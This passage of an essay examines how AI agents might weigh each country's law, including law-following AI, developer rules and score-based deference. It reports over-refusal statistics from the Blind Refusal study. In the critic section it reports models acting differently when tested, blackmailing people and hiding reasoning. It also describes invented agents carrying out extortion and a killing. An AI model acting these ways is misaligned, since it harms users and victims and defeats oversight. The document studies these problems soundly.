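Some evidence suggests that governments responded to the Millennium Challenge scorecards. A 2010 study by Hannes Öhler and colleagues found that countries just below the corruption threshold improved faster between 2002 and 2004 than countries further away. The effect faded over longer periods, and Dunning and colleagues point out that the agency's first round used 2002 scores, which left hardly any time to react. Even a solid result wouldn't show whether these governments reduced corruption or just talked about it more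 convincingly. AllAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reports that Liberia's finance ministry has an office devoted to eligibility, which held a four-day retreat in October 2026 on getting from a passing scorecard to a compact. Such an office could push through good reforms, but it has a reason to start with those that improve the scorecard.

The Bank's argument also doesn't cover pressure on the people who compile an index, which ended Doing Business. The governance indicators do have some protection against it. Outside organisations produce most of the answers, and the Bank publishes its code and most of its data, so altering one country's figures would be risky. Using many sources also limits what a government can gain by influencing one of them. If a source has a weight of 0.1, raising its reading by one point raises the country's score by only 0.1.

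But 0.1 is enough to move a country from just below a median to above it. The compilers also choose which sources to include and which dimension each question counts towards, and these choices change scores even when the data stay the same. While revising the indicators in 2025, the Bank asked the Millennium Challenge Corporation to comment on its plans. Consulting a major user was sensible, but the Corporation's decisions about who gets money depend on the result. With a fixed pass mark, every such choice matters more to somebody, and a country near the mark has the most to gain from a small change.

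## How AI systems are now told to treat the law of a place

An American judge deciding whether to enforce a Beijing judgment deals with one foreign legal system at a time. An AI system may advise people, or act for them, in a hundred countries on the same day, so its developer has to decide in advance how much the law of each place should count. Legal scholars have begun to propose answers, and developers have written their own.

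### Agents that refuse illegal orders

The main proposal is *Law-Following AI*, a Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025). They argue that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only producing text, should refuse to break the law for the people they work for. An agent should also refuse to use illegal means to a legal end, such as bribing a clerk when a shopkeeper tells it to get her licence quickly. The article is mostly about future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

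They worry about the alternative, an "AI henchman" that obeys the law only when obeying suits its user. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would expose the drugs.

In one invented case, a gang's AI agent finds a 16-year-old who has made money on cryptocurrency, creates fake pornographic images of him and threatens to send them to his family and classmates unless he hands over 90 percent of his holdings. In another, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill her election opponent, and they hack his campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A law-following agent would refuse both orders.

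O'Keefe and colleagues think their case is strongest for agents that work for the government, because legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits and fear of prison does not restrain an agent. In terms of formal legality, using a law-following agent in a government office builds in congruence. If such an agent replaced the licensing clerks who ignore the thirty-day limit, it would issue licences on time and refuse a manager's order to delay one.

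They are less sure which laws should count. They give the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law on compensating people for harm) much higher priority than niche rules, and say it matters much more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking. They don't want perfect obedience, and are open to letting an agent do things that may turn out to be illegal.

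An agent also has to work out what the law requires. If it relied on its own reading, it might act on very unorthodox conclusions. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more intuitive for the agent to predict how a court would rule, although some rules that bind the government never reach a court. The prediction must leave out the chance that the agent could bribe a judge, hide evidence or persuade the president to grant a pardon.

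That exclusion would matter a great deal in a country with weak congruence. Suppose the judges always side with the licensing ministry, whatever the statute says. An agent that only predicted judgments would conclude that the ministry may ignore the thirty-day limit, while an agent that left out all improper influence, not just its own, would rely on the statute. But the second agent would first have to know that the judges were under pressure and hadn't just read the statute in an unusual way, and outsiders often can't tell.

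### Whose law, and how just

Developers could instead choose ethical values and train agents to follow them. O'Keefe and colleagues object that developers are a small, unrepresentative group. The law's moral legitimacy is imperfect, they write, but "in a republic it nevertheless has the greatest legitimacy" of any single source of values. In the United States, for example, a bill needs wide agreement to pass, and courts can strike it down if it violates basic rights.

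They also give reasons that don't depend on democracy. People largely agree on where to find the law, legal rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims, and courts can settle disputes about what a rule means. These reasons are close to Fuller's requirements of publicity, clarity and congruence. They would apply to a one-party state with well-published statutes and dependable courts, although the democratic reasons would not.

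The article's legitimacy argument is about republics, and O'Keefe and colleagues assume US jurisdiction throughout their hypothetical cases. They end with ten open questions for researchers, including how to define an AI agent and how strictly it should obey the law. None covers which country's law an agent should follow or what it should do under an authoritarian government. The closest is the question about strictness, where they say that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

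They don't claim that the law should be the only constraint, and they leave room for agents to reason about ethics. An agent could therefore decline an order that is lawful but cruel. What the agent should do is less clear when the law requires cruelty, for instance when a statute obliges employers to report members of a banned religion. Ranking laws by branch doesn't help, because the ban may well be in the criminal code, which ranks near the top.

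Conflicts between countries' laws raise another difficulty. If one country orders a bank to hand over a client's records and another forbids it, the bank's agent breaks the second country's law by handing them over and the first's by refusing, so refusing is not the safe response that it is in both of the invented American cases.

One of the ten questions is about the concentration of power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single American judge could change how every law-following agent behaves, and suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges picked at random from around the country. In a one-party state, the party could change the agents' behavior by passing a statute. Human officials sometimes delay enforcing a bad law, but agents that strictly followed the new statute would carry it out the same day.

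### The workshop and a critic

In August 2025 the Institute for Law & AI, where several of the article's authors work, brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge to discuss the idea. Their report, published in May 2026 in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues), repeats the claim that democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate source of constraints than moral principles from outside the law. It does not discuss choice of law (the rules for deciding which country's law governs a case) or laws made by an illegitimate government.

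The participants did discuss perfect enforcement, which bears on these questions. People often resent it even for laws they support, and Lawfare's edition of the proceedings cites a speed camera that Zurich removed after it had generated millions in fines. Perfect enforcement of rules that nobody now enforces strictly could also have effects that legislators never intended. This concern is probably more serious for bad laws than for speed limits, since lax enforcement often makes a bad law bearable.

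The scholars also discussed how to test an AI system's legal reasoning. Because the law varies by jurisdiction, a good result in one country is weak evidence of how the system will do in another. In older results reported in the Fordham article, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Newer models do much better on the benchmark overall. But no model can recall a rule it has never seen, so better reasoning wouldn't have helped a model warn the pharmacist about the unpublished decree on medicine duties. Law-following agents are therefore likely to be least reliable in countries that publish their laws badly.

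One session covered international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which came closest to a law that applies across borders. Many governments have declared that their military use of AI must comply with it. AI agents could follow this law without first choosing between national legal systems, but much of it is hard to turn into instructions. For example, an attack is unlawful if it would do too much harm to civilians compared with the military advantage, and no formula exists for that comparison.

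Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, since Spain and the United Kingdom already treat some investment funds in roughly this way. But she disputes the claim about legitimacy, arguing that laws can lag behind society or carry the biases of dominant groups, and that the laws of different countries can conflict. She mentions these problems only briefly and doesn't propose a way to choose between countries' laws.

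She also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for loopholes, while one that follows the spirit has to work out the purpose behind a rule. In her view, this takes moral judgement and so brings back the disputes about values that law-following was supposed to avoid.

This second step does not follow, because an agent can work out what a legislature wanted without agreeing with it, as a historian can. But the distinction matters for unjust laws, such as China's offence of "picking quarrels". If one of the government's purposes for the offence is to prosecute critics, an agent that follows its spirit could do more harm than one that reads its words narrowly.

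Hernandez Delgado's main objection is technical. In experiments, some models have behaved well when they seemed to detect a test and differently when they didn't, and some have blackmailed people or hidden their reasoning. She therefore expects "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during certification and breaks it once supervision weakens. This would be a problem in any country, but it would be harder to detect where few people can check whether an agent obeys the law, because the law is hard to find or the courts won't hear a complaint.

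### What developers tell their models

O'Keefe and colleagues point to two early rules as signs that the industry was moving toward their position. In 2023 Anthropic published a list of principles, called a constitution, for training its model Claude. One was that the model should prefer the answer "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". The 12 February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, requires them to comply with "applicable laws", including by not producing illegal content or taking illegal actions.

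The word "applicable" doesn't settle whose law the model should follow. For a user in Hanoi, it could be the law of Vietnam, of the United States, where OpenAI is based, or of the country where the server runs. The rule also doesn't distinguish just laws from unjust ones. OpenAI has revised the document several times since, and by late 2025 it included a short list of uses that OpenAI rules out, among them persecution and mass surveillance. A government can make either legal, so the list limits how far a model should defer to the law. The limit depends on what the government wants to do, not on how it came to power or how well it follows its own rules.

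In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 list with a much longer constitution. When a request could do harm, Claude should weigh the rule of law and legitimate authority along with considerations such as privacy, political freedom and people's welfare. Anthropic also expects Claude to follow relevant laws as a conscientious professional would. But it describes conscience and professional culture as a backstop in case the law allows something terrible or the law itself gets worse, and it wants Claude to be part of that backstop. This is quite far from law-following AI, since the agent's own judgement can outweigh the law.

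The constitution also contains a legitimacy test for requests that would help someone gain or use power. Claude should ask whether people widely recognise the process as fair, or whether it relies on fraud, coercion or getting round constitutional limits. It should also ask whether elections, courts or a free press can hold the person or group to account, and whether they are acting openly or in secret.

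These questions partly overlap with formal legality. Acting in secret is often a failure of publicity, and evading constitutional limits is a failure of congruence. Accountability to courts fits Waldron's procedural conception better. Stability isn't part of the test, probably because Anthropic wrote it with coups and rigged elections in mind, rather than cases like a finance ministry that rewrites its customs rules every month.

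### How models respond to defective rules

Published rules show what developers want, which may differ from what their models do. In *Blind Refusal*, an April 2026 preprint, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar tested how models respond when someone asks for help getting around a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. In one test case, a journalist under an authoritarian government wants to evade censorship. One model gave useful advice and another refused.

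They sorted the reasons for disobeying into four families:

- The authority is illegitimate, for example because it seized power or exceeded its jurisdiction.
- The content of the rule is bad, for example because it is arbitrary, obsolete or unfair in how it spreads burdens.
- The rule is sound, but the authority applies it unfairly.
- The rule is valid and properly applied, but this person has a compelling reason to break it, such as an emergency or a conscientious objection.

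A control group of just and properly applied rules shows how often models help people evade rules that they should follow.

Several of the defects are failures of formal legality, though the study doesn't group them that way.

| Defect in the study | Family | What kind of failure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Retroactive rules | Application | Formal: non-retroactivity |
| Opacity | Application | Formal: publicity or clarity |
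| Selective enforcement | Application | Formal: congruence |
| Exceeding jurisdiction or delegated power | Illegitimate authority | Formal: congruence |
| No right of appeal | Application | Procedural |
| Unfair burdens or excessive personal costs | Content | Substantive |

The language model Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the cases as informal requests for help. Each invented user had to ask for help with the forbidden act itself, because many in earlier versions only wanted help with a complaint. Further automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, or in which the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave a separate reason to refuse. The final set had 1,290 cases, including about 210 controls.

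Pattison and colleagues gave every case to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5.4 then judged each answer without being told which model had written it. An answer counted as help only if the user could act on it. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these judgements and agreed with nearly all of them on whether the answer had helped.

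| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Helped with a defective rule | 24.6% |
| Helped with a just rule (control) | 4.2% |
| Refused or deflected on a defective rule | 75.4% |
| The same, leaving out cases that needed dangerous knowledge | 59.6% |
| Help rate by family, lowest (justified exception) | 22.7% |
| Help rate by family, highest (illegitimate authority) | 32.9% |
| Help rate by model, lowest (GPT-5.4-mini) | 7.7% |
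| Help rate by model, highest (Grok 4) | 58.0% |

The models distinguished between good and bad rules, helping about six times as often when the rule was defective. But they still failed to help in 75.4 percent of cases. That figure includes answers that offered sympathy or pointed to a lawyer, so it overstates how often models refused outright.

Grok 4 also helped with 33.5 percent of the controls. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it was more permissive and no better at distinguishing good rules from bad. That conclusion depends on the measure. Grok's help rate was 24.5 percentage points higher for defective rules than for just ones, slightly more than the average gap of 20.3 points, but it helped with defective rules only 1.7 times as often as with just ones.

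The judge found that the models considered whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5 percent of the defective-rule cases, but often still declined to help. This figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the judge credited models with this reasoning too readily.

The study's title phrase is also stronger than its main result. The judge recorded a separate harm, such as physical danger or legal trouble for the user, in about 70 percent of the answers that didn't help. By that count, at most 30 percent of those answers, or about 23 percent of all answers about defective rules, relied on the rule alone. The true share is probably higher, because the judge recorded separate harms too readily, but the study doesn't show that three-quarters of the answers were blind in this sense.

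It also covers much more than law. Only about a fifth of the defective rules came from national, regional or international authorities, and the rest came from sources such as employers, landlords, schools and online platforms. The help rates are for whole families of defects, so they don't show whether models treat a retroactive rule differently from one without a right of appeal.

Pattison and colleagues treat refusing to help someone evade a defective rule as a failure of moral reasoning. For formal defects, this is often only partly right. Suppose a government doubles an import duty in June and backdates the increase to March. It would be reasonable to help an importer resist the extra charge for March to June, when she couldn't have known about it, but the backdating is no reason to help her avoid the duty on goods that arrive in July. A model also has only the user's account. The study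 used only cases in which the description made the defect clear, but a real user can invent a retroactive rule or omit that she received notice.

In the journalist's case, the study and the law-following proposal can lead to opposite judgments. If her country's censorship statute counts as applicable law, an agent acting for her there would have to refuse to help her get round it, unless the agent's designers had left that statute off the list of laws to obey. Pattison and colleagues would count that refusal as a failure. If only American law counted, the advice would most likely be legal. The outcome depends almost entirely on whose law the agent follows, which neither the article nor the workshop settled.

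None of these proposals and rules bases the weight an AI system gives a country's law on a score like the World Justice Project's or the World Bank's. Anthropic's questions about legitimacy come closest to a graded test, since a process can be more or less fair and open. But Claude has to ask those questions about a particular use of power, with whatever facts it has at the time, and its answer about one ministry's request may not apply to the rest of the country's law.

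## Setting an AI system's deference by a legality score

O'Keefe and colleagues' moral argument for AI agents obeying the law applies to republics. A developer that accepts this argument but sells its system in a hundred countries has to judge how far the argument holds in each one. A published rule-of-law score looks like a convenient way to do this. The system could treat the law of a high-scoring country as a stronger reason to act or refuse than the law of a low-scoring country. None of the proposals described above goes this far, but using a score this way is a natural next step, and working out the details makes its problems easier to see.

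Deference here means the weight an AI system gives to a jurisdiction's law as a reason to act or refuse, apart from its own view of the law's merits. A system can defer to the law in three distinct activities.

### Not breaking, helping to enforce, and learning from the law

The most basic form of deference is not breaking the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who sets AI agents to work on a startup. One agent collects material from websites, perhaps against their terms of service, and another writes sales forecasts that may amount to fraud. Kolt calls such agents de facto subjects of law because their conduct either complies with the law or violates it, whatever their legal status.

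He treats agents that administer and enforce the law as a separate case. An agent does more than obey the law when it searches bank records for undeclared income on behalf of a tax office, or reports its user to the police, because people can obey a law without helping to punish anyone under it.

An AI system can also use the law as evidence of what people value. Suppose a hospital asks it whether to tell a patient's family about a diagnosis. Even if no statute settles the question, the country's privacy law may give some idea of what patients there expect.

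| What the system does | How formal legality bears on it | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't break the law | People can't fairly be expected to follow secret or backdated rules | Harm to others; the user's legal risk |
| Helps officials enforce the law | Officials who ignore the law may misuse the help | Whether the law is just; whether the accused gets a fair hearing |
| Takes the law as evidence of values | Very little | Whether people had a say in making the law; how old it is |

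Many reasons for not breaking the law don't depend on the quality of the state. An agent that buys food for a restaurant shouldn't order spoiled meat in either Venezuela or Denmark, because it would make diners just as ill in both countries. A low score for congruence can even be a reason for more care. If a country scores badly because its inspectors ignore river pollution, an agent that gave its law less weight would help factories pollute where nobody else was stopping them.

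The best argument for linking obedience to legality comes from Fuller. He saw a kind of bargain in which the government announces rules and undertakes to apply them, and the citizen's duty to obey depends on the government doing both. On this view, the pharmacist has little obligation to follow the unpublished decree on medicine duties. But a government usually keeps this bargain for some rules and breaks it for others, so a national score is weak evidence of whether it kept the bargain for a particular rule.

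Helping officials takes more trust in them. When an agent gives the police a name, the result depends directly on congruence, meaning whether the police and courts follow the law. But congruence is only reassuring if the law is decent. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries ban the same peaceful church, and that 90 of every 100 people reported go to prison in the orderly country and 30 in the disorderly one. An agent that helped more readily in the orderly country would help more where each report did, on average, three times as much harm.

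How well law reflects people's values depends mainly on who made it. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the legal scholar John Nay, who calls law "the most democratic encapsulation of the attitudes, norms and values of the governed", while admitting that it also reflects the structure of political power. That claim is plausible where people elect their legislators and can criticise them. In a one-party state, even one that publishes its laws well, the statutes are better evidence of what the party wants. A law's long survival is also weak evidence of what people believe. British officials wrote the ban on gay sex in India's 1860 penal code, and it was still there in 2018, when the Supreme Court ended its use against consenting adults.

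The three activities sometimes overlap. Some laws require people to report others, so refusing to help officials breaks the law. A developer that tells its system never to break the law, but to be cautious about helping officials, also has to decide which instruction takes priority when the two conflict.

### A cut-off

The simplest design is a cutoff score. The system gives full weight to the law of countries that score above it and little or no weight to the law of countries below it. The advantages are that the developer can publish the cutoff and users can look up which side their country is on.

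Measurement error can put a country on the wrong side of the line. Suppose the line is at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a country scores 52 with a margin of error of ±8 at 90 percent confidence. These figures are invented, but a country with several good sources might have a similar margin. One standard deviation is then 8 / 1.64 = 4.9 points, so the line is 2 / 4.9 = 0.41 standard deviations below the score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the true value lies below the line is about 34 percent.

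| Score | Chance that the true value is below 50 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50% |
| 52 | 34% |
| 55 | 15% |
| 58 | 5% |
| 60 | 2% |

The developer could require a score of 58 to be safer, but a country whose true value is 54 would then fail about 79 percent of the time, even though it belongs above the original threshold. A higher threshold makes the system less likely to trust a country wrongly but more likely to distrust one wrongly. Which mistake is worse depends on what the system does when it defers. Someone may go to prison if it wrongly trusts a country when helping its police, and someone may get ill if it wrongly distrusts a country when deciding whether to follow its food safety law.

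A country near the line could also cross it because of measurement error alone. If its true value stayed at 52 and the errors were independent from year to year, two successive scores would fall on opposite sides of the line about 45 percent of the time. In practice errors persist, so crossings would be less frequent, but each one would change the system's behaviour towards everyone in the country at once.

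### A sliding weight

A developer could avoid the sudden switch by letting the weight of the law rise gradually with the score. For example:

weight = (score − 30) / 50, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

A score of 52 gives a weight of 0.44, and the margin of ±8 gives a range from 0.28 to 0.60. A one-point change in the score now changes the weight by only 0.02.

The agent still has to either act or wait. Suppose a charity asks it to arrange the delivery of food parcels a day before the permit arrives. The good done by delivering early counts for 0.4 on the same scale. The agent waits if the law's weight is more than 0.4, which happens when the country's score is above 50. For this request, the sliding weight therefore works the same way as the cut-off, with the same 34 percent chance of error. If the reason for acting were stronger, the agent would wait only at a higher score.

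Spreading out the thresholds helps somewhat, because no single one decides everything and a government gains less by pushing its score up a point. But it makes the system hard to predict. The charity can't work out beforehand whether the agent will wait, because that depends on an unpublished number for the value of early food parcels.

A uniform discount also treats all laws alike. At a score of 35, the law against assault gets the same weight as the permit, 0.1. The developer could multiply the weight by the importance of the law, since O'Keefe and colleagues already rank some laws above others. If assault law had an importance of 10, its weight at a score of 35 would be 1.0, enough to outweigh a reason with a weight of 0.4. The ranking of laws would then largely determine the weights, and the country's score would mainly affect minor rules.

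### A starting estimate

In the third design, the score supplies only a first estimate of the chance that a law is sound, meaning here that the state made it properly and applies it as written. The agent then revises the estimate using facts about that particular law.

Suppose that chance is 0.6 in one country and 0.95 in another (all figures in this example are invented). The agent then finds the rule in the official gazette, dated before the conduct in question, along with court decisions that apply it as written. If a search finds all of this for 90 percent of sound rules and 10 percent of unsound ones, the evidence is nine times as likely if the rule is sound.

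Bayes' rule tells the agent how to revise its guess. It converts the probability into odds, multiplies by nine, and converts back:

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Odds that the rule is sound | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 |
| Odds after the evidence | 13.5 | 171 |
| Revised estimate | 13.5 / 14.5 = 0.93 | 171 / 172 = 0.99 |

The gap between the two countries' estimates shrinks from 35 points to 6. Errors in the score also matter less. If the first country's starting estimate should have been 0.5, the revised figure would be 0.90 instead of 0.93. But the chance of an unsound rule is still about 12 times higher in the first country, which matters for a system that handles thousands of rules there.

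Evidence can also count against a rule. If the search finds nothing, and that is nine times as likely for an unsound rule, the estimates fall to 0.14 and 0.68. High starting estimates are therefore risky, because at 0.68 the agent would still probably trust a rule that it had good reason to doubt. Proof of a defect should count for much more. If the gazette shows that a duty took effect three months before publication, the agent knows the duty was retroactive without estimating a probability.

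A score of 52 doesn't mean that 52 percent of a country's rules are sound, so someone would have to work out how scores translate into starting estimates. Lawyers could check a random sample of rules in each of twenty countries and compare the results with the scores. With 200 rules per country, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if 60 percent of a country's rules were sound. This would be a large project, and a developer that paid for it would no longer need the index for those countries, because it would have measured soundness there directly.

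### When the evidence is missing

The revision works best for ordinary published law in countries with good records. An agent with internet access can find a statute, check its date and read the cases. A user can help by supplying the notice she received or the decision she wants to challenge.

The agent can't find an unpublished decree, an internal circular or a secret interpretation. A law passed last week has no record of how it is applied. Lower courts in many countries don't publish their decisions, so there may be no public record of how clerks and judges apply even an old licensing statute. Sometimes the agent has no internet access or has to answer within seconds.

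These gaps are likely to be widest in countries with low scores, which limits what the agent can learn there. Suppose that in the first country a search finds the supporting documents for only 30 percent of sound rules, and still for 10 percent of unsound ones. A successful search raises the estimate from 0.60 to only 0.82, and a failed search lowers it only to 0.54. Since most searches would fail, the agent's estimate would usually stay close to where it started. The agent therefore relies on the score most in these countries, where the score matters most and where old polls and few sources often make it least reliable, even though this design seems the least dependent on the score.

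### One country, many kinds of law

A national average may say little about a particular statute or region. Suppose a country has equal numbers of commercial and security rules, and 90 percent of the commercial rules but only 30 percent of the security rules are sound. The average is 0.6. If an agent started from that average and then saw evidence nine times as likely for a sound rule as for an unsound one, it would put the probability that any rule is sound at 0.93. Starting from the separate rates would give about 0.99 for commercial rules and 0.79 for security rules, so the agent would trust a security rule, such as a police statute, too much.

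The obvious fix is a separate starting estimate for each branch of law. The New York appeals court did something similar when it refused to let reports about political cases in China decide a business dispute. The indices help somewhat, because the World Justice Project scores civil justice, criminal justice and regulatory enforcement separately. They help much less with regions, because most countries have only national scores, though the Project has scored Mexico's states. Neither of the main indices has a separate score for security law, where the risk is greatest.

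Before using any score, the system also has to pick a country. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists as candidates the locations of the user, the developer and the server, and the places where the system's actions affect people. A Danish user might ask an agent on an Irish server to collect data about people in Venezuela. Denmark's score is near the top and Venezuela's is at the bottom, so the choice of country matters more than any refinement of the scale.

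### Cruel law in an orderly state

A reader's comment on *Law-Following AI 3*, a post in the online series where O'Keefe first set out his proposal, raises the moral objection that a law-following AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews to the Nazis "because it was the lawful thing to do". The commenter's other examples are returning escaped slaves and helping the Gestapo hunt partisans. The commenter also worries about Britain, where the government was then restricting protest, because a country that is free now may not be in thirty years.

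Most of these examples involve helping officials, so a developer could partly address them by telling its system neither to break the law nor to enforce it. But in occupied Poland, the German authorities made it a capital offence to shelter Jews, and a system that followed this rule would have refused to help someone hide a Jewish family. A legality score would not fix this, because a published decree that officials enforced without exception would score well on publicity and congruence.

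The best defence of the score is that it was not meant to measure justice, and that a separate limit should deal with cruelty. Kolt and colleagues consider it clear that a well-aligned system won't comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. Where domestic law violates human rights, they suggest aligning systems with international human rights law instead. One advantage over a developer's own list of values is that governments negotiated the treaties. More than 170 states have joined the main treaty on civil and political rights. China has signed it but not ratified it, so a developer that applied it there would be holding the country to obligations it hasn't fully accepted.

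A limit of this kind settles the worst cases but leaves many others unresolved. Kolt and colleagues ask about a tax law that takes money from most of the population and that nobody has challenged, and about one that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it. Neither law would necessarily breach a treaty. Both could be public, stable and faithfully applied, so an agent relying on a high legality score would defer to them. A substantive index might give the country a slightly lower score without identifying the law at fault.

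Kolt and colleagues warn that letting AI systems pick which laws to follow could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. Under score-based deference, if millions of agents took the law less seriously in a low-scoring country, more people there would ignore it, and the score might fall further. Agents that followed the licensing statute when clerks didn't would have the opposite effect.

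### Coups and captured courts

Some scores are still based on household polls taken before a coup, and even new expert surveys appear only once a year. An AI system using scores from last October's index could spend months helping a military government because of how experts rated the elected government it replaced.

A developer can respond to a coup before the index is updated. Kolt and colleagues point out that some ways of building law into an AI system are faster than others. Retraining a model takes a long time, but a developer can rewrite a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every request, in an afternoon. The developer could mark a country as "under review" on the day of the coup. In the starting-estimate design, the system would treat news of the coup as more evidence.

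This works for coups because they happen on a known date. A government that captures its courts usually does so over years, through appointments, disciplinary cases and changes to the retirement age, and no single step is an obvious point to intervene. The developer would have to decide when the courts had been captured, which is the kind of judgement it adopted a score partly to avoid. It would also have to decide when to restore its trust, as the European Commission did with Poland in 2024, and governments would press it hard both to withdraw trust and to restore it.

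When an AI system helps officials, a sensible precaution is to make its deference harder to gain than to lose. If a false alarm stops it from helping a police force for a month, the police can still do the work themselves, but if it keeps working for them for a month after a real coup, it may help find the people the new government wants to arrest.

### Local law binds people whatever the score

An agent that gave Vietnamese law half weight wouldn't reduce anyone's legal liability. A court in Hanoi could still fine the developer or jail the user, and the police could easily reach the developer's local staff. If, as Kolt and colleagues argue, a system designed to comply with the law doesn't absolve its developer or user of responsibility, one designed to comply less is even less likely to.

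A developer that wants to operate legally in a country with a low score still has to follow the law there or leave. The score could guide choices that the law leaves open, such as whether to offer a service to the police, how much user data to keep in the country, or whether to give officials information they have asked for but can't legally demand. These choices mostly concern helping to enforce the law, so a score for how officials behave is at least relevant to them.

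For users, accurate advice matters more than the agent's own deference. A shopkeeper who wants to open before her licence arrives needs to know what the statute requires, what the clerks usually do, and what could happen to her if an inspector visits. In a country with weak congruence, the consequences of a visit may be quite uncertain. The official fine might be small, but an inspector could demand a bribe or close the shop. An agent that told her only that the licensing law carried little weight there would be giving her bad advice.

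### Different treatment for people in low-scoring countries

Under any of the three designs, two people making the same request could get different answers because of where they live. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a similar problem in their report on the Cambridge workshop. A law-following agent might learn that men commit more violent crimes than women, and then refuse a request from a man that it would grant to a woman. In some legal systems this could be indirect discrimination, even if nobody intended it. With score-based deference, the developer would intend the difference, and country of residence is closely related to nationality and ethnicity.

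If an AI agent is more willing to help people get around rules in countries with low legality scores, its users there gain some freedom, but other people lose protection. For example, a factory owner could get help avoiding a safety rule that the same agent would refuse to help him avoid in Denmark, and his workers would bear the risk.

The reply is that equal treatment doesn't require trusting every legal system equally. The pharmacist with a secret decree against her needs help that a Danish pharmacist seldom needs, and an AI system that told both to obey their officials would fail her. The objection is therefore strongest when the rules are the same and only the countries differ.

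The starting estimate reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent relies on a rule only if the chance that it is sound is at least 0.95. In the earlier example, identical evidence gives 0.93 in one country and 0.99 in the other, so the agent relies on the rule only in the second. To get from 0.93 to 0.95, a person in the first country would need further evidence that is about 1.4 times as likely if the rule is sound as if it isn't, perhaps one more court decision. To match the other country's estimate, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 114 instead of nine. That is a heavy burden to put on someone because of how other officials in her country behave.

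### Who chooses the index

A developer's choice of index would raise some countries and lower others, as the example of China and India without the rights factor showed. The developer would also have to choose the cutoff or formula for setting deference and decide whether to override the score after a coup. Governments would reasonably treat these choices as political, and they would have the same reasons to game the score as they had with Doing Business.

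Kolt and colleagues complain that key decisions about how AI systems should behave are often opaque and lack public input. They want outsiders to see the instructions developers use and their legal choices, including which jurisdiction's law a system follows. A developer that used a legality score should at least publish the index, the edition and the formula, so that anyone could check the arithmetic and dispute the choice.

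Defenders of a score can fairly say that the alternatives are political too. Giving every country's law equal weight favours whoever is in power in each country. Applying only American law would impose decisions made in Washington on other countries. Leaving it to the model's judgement is also a choice by the developer, and one that outsiders would find harder to examine than a published number. This is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't give a company authority to grade other countries' laws. An index can make the grading more consistent, but it doesn't give the people in those countries any more say in it.

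### Checking the law itself

An agent could instead skip the country's score and check the particular law. Three questions cover most of formal legality for someone who has to decide what to do now:

1. Publication: did the state publish the rule where the people it binds could find it?
2. Retroactivity: does the rule apply to conduct from before its publication?
3. Application: do officials and courts apply it as written?

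To check the duty on imported medicine, the agent would look for the decree in the gazette, compare its date with the shipment's, and look for customs rulings in similar cases. If the decree isn't there, the pharmacist has a strong argument, whatever the country's score. If it is there and predates the shipment, she needs a different argument. The check also avoids most of the earlier objections, because it concerns one rule, uses current facts and applies the same standard in every country. It does not protect against cruel laws, which can pass all three questions.

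The first two questions can mostly be answered from the record, but the third is much harder. The workshop report notes that judicial opinions often deliberately omit parts of the reasoning behind the decision. A judgment given under pressure from a minister may read like a faithful application of the statute. The written cases are therefore weakest as evidence where courts are under pressure.

The third question also requires an agent to keep two estimates separate. O'Keefe and colleagues want an agent that predicts a court's ruling to ignore the possibility of bribery, as an American federal court should when it predicts how a state's highest court would rule. This is the right way to work out what the law requires. But to find out whether officials apply the law as written, the agent has to account for bribes. If it used one estimate for both purposes, it would either mistake corruption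 for law or miss the corruption.

It is also unclear whether current systems can do the check reliably. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a post about an open testbed called LARA, reports on leading models in realistic agent jobs. In earlier tests, all of them routinely took actions that would violate EU law. The testers then gave them the jurisdiction, the text of the law and worked examples of the exact breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31 to 44 percent. The best model reached 70 percent, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, levelled off at 39 percent.

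These tests measured whether models obeyed the law, not whether they could judge if a rule was sound, so a model might do better at the check than at compliance. But the results make it risky to assume that the text of a law is enough. Mistakes in checking also weaken the evidence. Suppose the agent in the earlier example misreads one search in five and reports the opposite of what it found. A favourable report is then about 2.8 times as likely for a sound rule as for an unsound one, instead of nine times. The first country's estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.81 rather than 0.93, and the second country's from 0.95 to 0.98.

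Tests of how models treat defective rules have mostly used clear cases. Pattison and colleagues kept a case only if a careful reader could identify the defect from the description. Their filter against debatable rules mainly removed cases of unfair application, where complicated regulations or automated enforcement were frustrating but not clearly unjust. These choices made sense for their study, but a real importer's dispute over whether a customs circular changed the rules or only explained them would probably not have passed the filter.

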